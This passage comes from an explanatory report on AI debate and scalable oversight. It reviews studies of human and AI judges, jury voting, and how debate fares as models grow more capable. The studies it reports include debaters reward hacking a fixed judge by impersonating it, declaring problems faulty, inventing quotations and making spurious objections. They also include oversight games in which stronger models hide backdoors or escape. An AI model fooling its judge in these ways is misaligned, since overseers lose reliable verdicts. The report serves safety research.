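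The study had 507 human judges across five conditions. In each condition, about half the judges started with a false general belief about their topic. Each judge chose a statement, read or took part in a single exchange, and chose again. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. In consultancy, one copy defended either the true or the false statement and answered the judge's questions.

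Among the 92 judges who read a debate and answered the question it was about, accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 correct) to 57.6% (53 correct). Among the 80 who had a consultant, it fell from 51.3% (41 correct) to 48.8% (39 correct).

The rise in accuracy after debate is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is not impressive. If 92 people guessed at random between two statements, at least 53 would be right about 9% of the time. The debate group also started below 50%, so even judges who changed their minds at random would have improved a little. The consultant defended the false statement half the time, so the study did not compare debate with an adviser who chooses which statement to defend.

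The judges had some idea of when they were right. In pooled data from people who had read a debate alone or before a group discussion, accuracy was about 61% overall and 74% among those who were at least 75% confident. Someone who must act on the verdicts could therefore accept the confident ones and have the rest checked again.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues point out that the models had probably learned many of these facts in training, so they had little to learn from debate. Debaters could still persuade them to give up a correct answer, and Gemma's result suggests that false refutations can easily mislead a weak judge.

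Carro and colleagues also instructed some AI judges to start from a false belief. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy in this condition from 3.5% to 20.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. They told the judges to keep to the assigned point of view but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so the results may partly reflect how each model resolved that conflict.

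### When looking for a flaw makes the judge more confident

Judges can also go wrong when they have to find a refutation themselves. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The participants saw an answer from GPT-4, knowing that the model was usually but not always right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate from GPT-4.

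GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer without reading it would have been right slightly more often than either group and avoided about 16 hours of research.

On average, the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when the answer was wrong. One participant who accepted a wrong answer explained, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

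Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and 20 minutes of research would expose one wrong answer in five and never cast doubt on a right one. A judge who finds no mistake should become only slightly more confident, going from 75% to about 79%. Across wrong answers, the judge's average confidence should fall to about 63%, because it drops to zero whenever the research exposes the mistake. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, so they probably gave too much weight to weak searches.

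The lists did little to improve the searches. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Many of the useful ones would also have taken a long time to research properly.

In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people could chat with a weaker model, GPT-3.5, before answering similar questions. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. Showing people a short argument for each side raised their score to 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's.

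These were simple forms of help, and a refuter who pointed to the actual mistake might have done better. Still, Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test with human judges in which any such method had beaten a leading AI model that chooses its own side and argues unopposed. Carro and colleagues' experiment is not such a test, because they assigned the consultant's side.

### When more judges help

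One possible remedy for an unreliable judge is to ask several judges and take a majority vote. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, by Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, states the classic result supporting this, the Condorcet jury theorem. If judges decide independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, adding judges makes the majority more accurate. *Violations of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* shows that if each judge is more likely to be wrong, a larger jury is more likely to get the answer wrong.

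| Number of independent judges | Majority right if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each judge is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The same judges may be right 60% of the time about most questions but only 40% of the time about those that trigger a common bias. A jury of 101 such judges would then nearly always be right about ordinary questions and nearly always be wrong about the others. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) argues that this makes debate vulnerable, because debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots. He proposes juries as a partial remedy but warns that they can amplify a bias the jurors share.

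In Carro and colleagues' study, combining human judges' votes improved accuracy a little. After the debates, individual judges were right about 61% of the time, the majority vote 62.5%, and a vote weighted by confidence 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate made no difference.

AI judges often make the same mistakes, especially if they are copies of one model. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked a small Qwen model to judge the same pairs of answers several times. One vote was right 46.3% of the time, the majority of three 47.5%, and the majority of five 48.2%. For the Qwen models, the correlation between the errors of different votes was at least 0.94, and at 1 extra votes would add nothing. Juries of models from different companies also did worse than independent judges would have.

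*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examines 83 cases in which one AI judge was confident and wrong. A jury of three other models gave the same wrong answer in 82 of them. The jury's answer was the median of its members' verdicts, so they did not all have to agree. A second opinion is of little use if it repeats the first judge's confident mistakes.

Discussion can make a panel of identical models worse. Carro and colleagues set up panels of three or seven AI judges and gave most of the judges a true belief about the topic and the rest a false one, or the reverse. Each panel read a debate and then discussed it. The table shows how often judges in the minority changed their minds during the discussion.

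| Panel | Minority was right and gave up | Minority was wrong and came round |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from a mix of models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges from a mix of models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Among identical judges, wrong minorities held out better than right ones, although the right ones had been more confident before the discussion. In mixed panels, right minorities held out better. This contrast between identical and mixed panels is statistically clear only with seven judges. The judges in mixed panels differed in their invented personalities as well as their models, so the variety of models may not be the reason. Because the judges were instructed what to believe, some may also simply have kept to a false belief more firmly than others did to a true one.

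Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3% but lowered that of panels of seven identical judges from 50.9% to 48.1%. Requiring three identical judges to agree lowered accuracy more, from 92.6% to 81.9% when two of the three had started with the true belief.

### Allowing for questions that the judge gets wrong

The UK AI Security Institute has proposed a form of debate that could tolerate a judge with unknown blind spots. The refuter may overrule the judge on a small share of questions, whether or not the judge was right. The claimant can then win only with an argument that holds up even if any such share of the judge's answers are wrong. An honest claimant whose argument depends on a few crucial answers will lose, much as it would under the sensitivity protocol.

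That share should be set using the judge's error rate on the questions that debates end with, which may be much higher than its error rate on ordinary questions. Even if a judge is wrong about only one ordinary question in a thousand, skilled debaters may steer most of their disputes to the kind of question it gets wrong, as models trained against an AI judge do when they find ways to fool it. The questions that debates end with often have no answer key, but researchers could give a sample of them to larger teams of experts with more time and see how often the original judge was wrong.

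## How the costs change as AI systems become more capable

A judge who copes well with one generation of AI debaters may do worse with the next. As debaters become more capable, refuters can find flaws that weaker ones miss, but claimants leave fewer flaws to find, and both sides can argue more persuasively for false conclusions. Whether refuters gain overall depends on which of these abilities grows fastest and whether the judge improves too.

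### Finding a flaw and getting it accepted

A true refutation defeats a flawed plan only if the refuter finds it and the judge accepts it, so its chance of success is the chance that the refuter finds it times the chance that the judge accepts it once the refuter presents it.

Suppose a refuter finds the flaw in 40% of flawed plans, and the judge accepts the refutation 90% of the time. The refuter then defeats 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of flawed plans. Now suppose a more capable refuter finds the flaw in 80% of them. Many of the additional flaws are subtle, and the claimant also defends its plan more skilfully, so the judge accepts only 40% of the refutations. This refuter defeats 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of flawed plans, slightly fewer than before, even though it finds twice as many flaws.

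The judge may also accept a false refutation of a sound plan. The table adds the chance of this error and assumes that half of all plans are flawed. All the numbers are invented.

| | Earlier systems | More capable systems |
|---|---|---|
| Refuter finds the flaw | 40% | 80% |
| Judge accepts the true refutation | 90% | 40% |
| Flawed plans defeated | 36% | 32% |
| Sound plans defeated | 5% | 30% |
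| Correct verdicts | 65.5% | 51% |
| Share of defeated plans that were flawed | 88% | 52% |

The more capable refuter wins more often, 31% of the time instead of 20.5%, because it defeats six times as many sound plans. But a defeated plan is now hardly more likely to be flawed than a plan picked at random. (The model leaves out flawed plans that fall to a false objection, when the judge is right by luck.)

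As refuters become very capable, they also have less to gain from searching better, and their success depends more on whether the judge accepts their refutations. A refuter that already finds 80% of flaws can increase its success by at most a quarter by finding the rest, whereas raising the judge's acceptance rate from 40% to 80% would double it.

If the claimant and refuter improve together, the chance of finding a flaw can rise or fall, because the refuter searches better but the claimant also hides flaws better. For fragile arguments, the minimum number of judgements that Li and colleagues proved applies however capable the refuter is, unless the refuter can recognise false sub-claims without asking anyone.

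If the refuter falls behind, it finds fewer flaws or takes longer to find them. For example, testers at the UK AI Security Institute needed far longer to break the safeguards of the newer of two systems.

If the claimant and refuter become more capable while the judge stays the same, the refuter may find more flaws, but the judge may become worse at telling true refutations from false ones. This can happen whether or not the refuter keeps up with the claimant.

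### Larger models as critics and as targets

The earliest measurements cover models that improve in both roles at once. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained five language models of increasing capability to summarise some aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. People found something to criticise in more than 85% of the weakest models' summaries but less than 70% of the best models'. Even among summaries with known flaws, those from larger models were harder to criticise.

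The larger models' ability to criticise grew faster than this difficulty. A larger model that wrote a flawed summary was more likely than a smaller one to give a helpful criticism of it. People found deliberately hidden flaws in summaries 45% of the time with a model's criticisms to help them and 27% of the time without. They also made more criticisms with this help, and a similar share were valid, about 71% compared with 73% without it.

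These models were trained to imitate criticisms that people wrote. They were not trained to win arguments. Saunders and colleagues did not know whether the trend would hold if both roles were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. They had no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental, and results on artificial tasks such as addition and alphabetising were less clear.

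They also compared how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could explain the flaw, and found no clear sign that the gap between the two closed as models grew. A refuter that knows an answer is wrong but can't say why has the same problem as the honest debater in the physics debates at OpenAI.

### More persuasive debaters

Two sets of experiments in 2024 tested whether stronger debaters make judges more likely to reach the right answer. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about short stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Each debater defended one of two answers and could quote the story, and a program marked the quotations that appeared in it. After a debate, AI judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% with no help, and human judges were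 right 88% of the time, compared with 60%.

Khan and colleagues then compared 20 AI debaters, measuring persuasiveness by how often a judge chose a debater's answer, whether or not it was correct. Every debater did better when defending the correct answer, and this advantage grew with persuasiveness, so more persuasive pairs led to more accurate verdicts. When a single consultant argued unopposed, accuracy fell as the consultant became more persuasive. The consultant can leave out a passage that contradicts its answer, and the judge has no way to know the passage exists.

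The quotation checker was important because, as Khan and colleagues point out, a dishonest debater could otherwise invent a version of the story in which its answer was right. When human judges chose wrongly after a debate, it was usually because the honest debater had picked weak quotations. Accuracy therefore depended more on how well the honest debater searched for evidence than on whether the judge was willing to accept it.

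In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of questions, including mathematics, logic and science, and found a weaker effect. The correct side again had an advantage with every debater. This advantage seemed to grow slightly with the debaters' strength on questions about a hidden text, but there was no clear trend where the judge could see everything the debaters could. A debater won more often when it could choose the most persuasive of four drafts, but the verdicts did not noticeably improve. On questions with no hidden text, a judge as capable as the debaters did worse after a debate than when it answered alone.

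Neither group trained its debaters to win, but Arnesen, Rein and Michael did in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), again using hidden stories. Training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, and the trained debater's speeches contained almost twice as many quoted words.

The improvement may have had little to do with refutation. Judges were right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. Single-round debates, in which neither debater could answer the other, produced verdicts as accurate as two-round debates. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that seeing evidence for both answers explains most of the benefit, so their experiment supports having two claimants more than it supports having a refuter.

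### What happens as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used four games to measure how often a weaker model can catch or control a stronger one. They gave each model a chess-style Elo rating for each role and compared these ratings with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of general ability based on people's votes. Under Elo, a player rated 400 points above its opponent should win about ten games out of eleven.

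The table shows their estimates for a 400-point gap in general ability. The estimates assume that developers bridge the gap in the best number of steps, with each trusted model vetting a somewhat stronger one, which then vets the next.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct answer after two stronger models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy through group discussion | 13.5% |
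| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that a stronger model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

In all four games, the estimated success rate generally falls as the gap widens. Debate looks far better than the other games, but its rate approaches the 50% that a judge would get by guessing. The figures extrapolate from straight lines that Engels and colleagues fitted to the results of simplified games, so they are a poor guide to how often real oversight would fail.

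The slopes of these lines may be more informative, because they show how much each role gains from general ability. If the slopes differ, equal gains in general ability change the balance between the roles. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each extra 100 points of general ability add 50 points to an attacker's rating and 20 to an overseer's. If the two start even and both gain 400 points of general ability, the attacker ends up 120 points ahead, and the overseer's chance of winning falls from 50% to about 33%.

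In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from general ability than overseers did, because stronger models more often wrote a hidden flaw that worked. A working flaw was no more likely to escape the reviewer if a stronger model had written it. In the main debate test, judges improved with general ability, but stronger debaters made little difference to how often the judge was right, since both sides improved together. In the experiments with hidden stories, by contrast, a fixed judge did gain from better debaters.

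### Training both sides against a fixed judge

In August 2026, Brown-Cohen and Kenton, with colleagues at Google DeepMind, reported a direct test of what happens when both sides learn but the judge stays fixed. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

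One model played both sides. It wrote a solution as the claimant, then read that solution and wrote a short critique as the refuter. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If the judge voted that it was correct six times, the claimant's reward was 0.75 and the refuter's was 0.25. Training made the kinds of response that earned high rewards more common. In one comparison condition, the judge saw only the solution, and in another, the reward was based on the true answers.

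| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's votes on the solution alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge's votes after a critique | 74.7% | Stayed near the peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

The refuter closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's votes and training on the true answers. The gain of two percentage points is small and is based on only three training runs without a refuter and four with one. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty by treating repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

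The results after the peak matter more. Without a refuter, the claimant's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to fool the judge, a problem called reward hacking. The claimant inserted comments that pretended to come from the judge, relied on shortcuts, and declared some problems faulty. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions impersonated another participant. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The impersonation did not appear when there was a refuter. A developer who has no true answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so a method that stays near its peak accuracy is much more useful than one whose accuracy then falls.

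Brown-Cohen and Kenton tried two variants that show how easily the benefit can disappear. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking than asking about one. The clearest evidence here of what happens when the refuter falls behind the claimant comes from preliminary tests, in which using a refuter that did not learn alongside the claimant worked no better than using none, and sometimes worse.

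Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reached a different result with less intense pressure. Instead of training models, it generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then simulated each side choosing its most successful drafts. Adding a refuter usually improved the chosen solutions, but choosing the refuter's most successful critiques added almost no further improvement. The claimant only picked from existing drafts, so it may never have discovered tricks that an ordinary refuter couldn't handle. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a stronger refuter might become useful only when the claimant starts to exploit the debate.

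### When the refuter fools the judge

The refuter in the Google DeepMind experiment did not learn to be honest, even though one version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only mistakes that mattered. Early in training it often conceded, but later it rarely did, because a concession earned less reward than an objection. It pointed out steps the claimant had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number was supposed to be real or complex.

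In preliminary experiments with no length limit, critiques grew much longer, and the refuter won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias towards long answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the claimant's accuracy then collapsed. If the judge rejects nearly every solution, right or wrong, the claimant gets almost the same reward for a correct answer as for an incorrect one, so it has little to learn from.

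They think the refuter has a clear advantage in this form of debate, because the claimant has to write a solution that will survive any critique, while the refuter sees the solution before choosing what to attack. They also expect training to produce a refuter that fools the judge unless the rules restrict it.

A similar experiment by another team, which Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare with their own, supports this. Its refuter also learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking grew worse during training, but the claimant's accuracy rose. That experiment used easier problems, most of which the model could already solve, so the team limited how long the model could reason.

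Training can make the claimant more accurate even when the judge's verdicts are unreliable, because it depends on how often the judge accepts correct solutions compared with wrong ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. The judge would reject a correct solution 70% of the time, but training would still favour correct solutions because they would be rewarded three times as often as wrong ones.

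Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a dishonest refuter because they want to train a better claimant and discard the refuter afterwards. They compare the refuter to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. Such a refuter is much less useful to a manager deciding on a single launch, because the manager needs the verdict itself to be correct.

### What a word limit gains and loses

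Limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words kept the refuter from dominating. The refuter lost part of its reward for every word over the limit but could reason privately for as long as it liked, so the limit restricted how much it could show the judge without restricting its search. Khan and colleagues had also limited debaters to 150 words per argument, because their AI judges favoured longer arguments.

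Results were similar with all three word limits. A limit removes the advantage of writing more, but at 150 words the refuter became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated.

Some true refutations need more space than a short limit allows. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that a limit can stop a refuter from explaining a subtle mistake clearly enough for the judge to follow. The 216-character post that refuted the Jacobian conjecture would have fitted easily in a 150-word critique, but the disproof of the unit distance conjecture could not have. A short limit therefore favours refuters when a flaw is easy to show and claimants when it is hard to explain. As plans become longer and more technical, more of their flaws may be hard to explain.

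### When a rebuttal helps

A rebuttal lets the claimant answer the critique before the judge decides. In preliminary tests with the ordinary judge, Brown-Cohen and Kenton found no benefit from adding one. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant difference between one turn and three, and Elasky and colleagues found that almost all the benefit came from the refuter's opening speech.

A rebuttal did help when the judge was weaker. Brown-Cohen and Kenton stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited its written assessment to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. The refuter then learned to invent quotations from the solution and falsely accuse the claimant of misreading the problem. Letting the claimant reply kept the judge's verdicts more reliable and raised the claimant's accuracy almost to the level it reached with the ordinary judge and no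 rebuttal.

A judge who can read the solution carefully doesn't need the claimant to point out a false quotation, but the reply probably helps a judge who can't to spot the bluff. The claimant's conduct wasn't ideal either, since its replies contained words in capital letters and accusations against the refuter.

In Arcadia Alignment's simulations, rebuttals improved solutions to programming problems and visual puzzles but made the chosen proofs worse on Lean tasks. On the Lean tasks, the claimant won more often but was right less often, which suggests that rebuttals helped the claimant defend faulty proofs. The pattern was similar on 28 questions selected for difficulty and 30 picked at random, but these samples are small for comparing three subjects.

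### Knowing the truth and convincing the judge

A smaller experiment by Brown-Cohen and Kenton comes close to measuring the two parts of the model separately. They kept the claimant fixed and trained only the refuter, using the true answers. The refuter learned to say whether a solution was correct reasonably well when its reward depended on that, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on leading the judge to the correct verdict.

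The two rewards are not directly comparable, and detecting that an answer is wrong is easier than finding the mistake. Still, the refuter apparently had information it could not easily convey to the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge stuck too firmly to its initial assessment. A better search would not help with either problem.

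People are also a fixed judge, at least over the few years it takes to develop several generations of AI systems. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested how well language models could persuade people of true and false claims. When people were unsure of the answer, the models persuaded them of both equally well. False claims were relatively less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. But people gave only 21% of their first answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

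The truth also had a smaller advantage when the persuaders were language models than when they were human. This could be because the models were more persuasive in general, in which case the advantage may shrink further as they improve. Or the models may have been more persuasive when they argued for positions they were biased towards. The participants were in conversations rather than debates, so a refuter might have restored some of the advantage, but only if people who didn't know the answer could recognise which of two persuasive speakers was right.

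### Which improvements help which side

Better searching helps the refuter when the judge can check the result without relying on how well either side writes. For example, an input that crashes a program is just as convincing when it is described clumsily. Honest refuters who search better therefore gain more from tools that let the judge run such a test or confirm that a quotation is real. A judge who improves along with the debaters also helps honest refuters, provided that they stay ahead of the judge. Elasky and colleagues found a benefit only where the refuter was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

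The claimant benefits when it improves and the refuter doesn't, or when it can defend longer arguments that fail if any step is wrong. Some of this advantage is deserved, since a more capable claimant makes fewer mistakes. If the refuter finds no flaws, the plan may be sound.

Either side gains by speaking longer, using emphatic language, inventing quotations or impersonating the judge. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the claimant exploited the judge when nobody opposed it, and the refuter did so when its critiques had no length limit. A rise in either side's win rate is therefore poor evidence that the side has become better at its job.

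A developer can check whether the refuter's wins indicate real flaws by comparing how often it defeats flawed plans with how often it defeats sound ones. In the invented example at the start, the difference shrinks from 31 percentage points to two, even though the refuter wins more often. Measuring this requires problems with known answers or deliberately planted flaws, and the result would be misleading if debaters learned to treat those problems differently from real plans.
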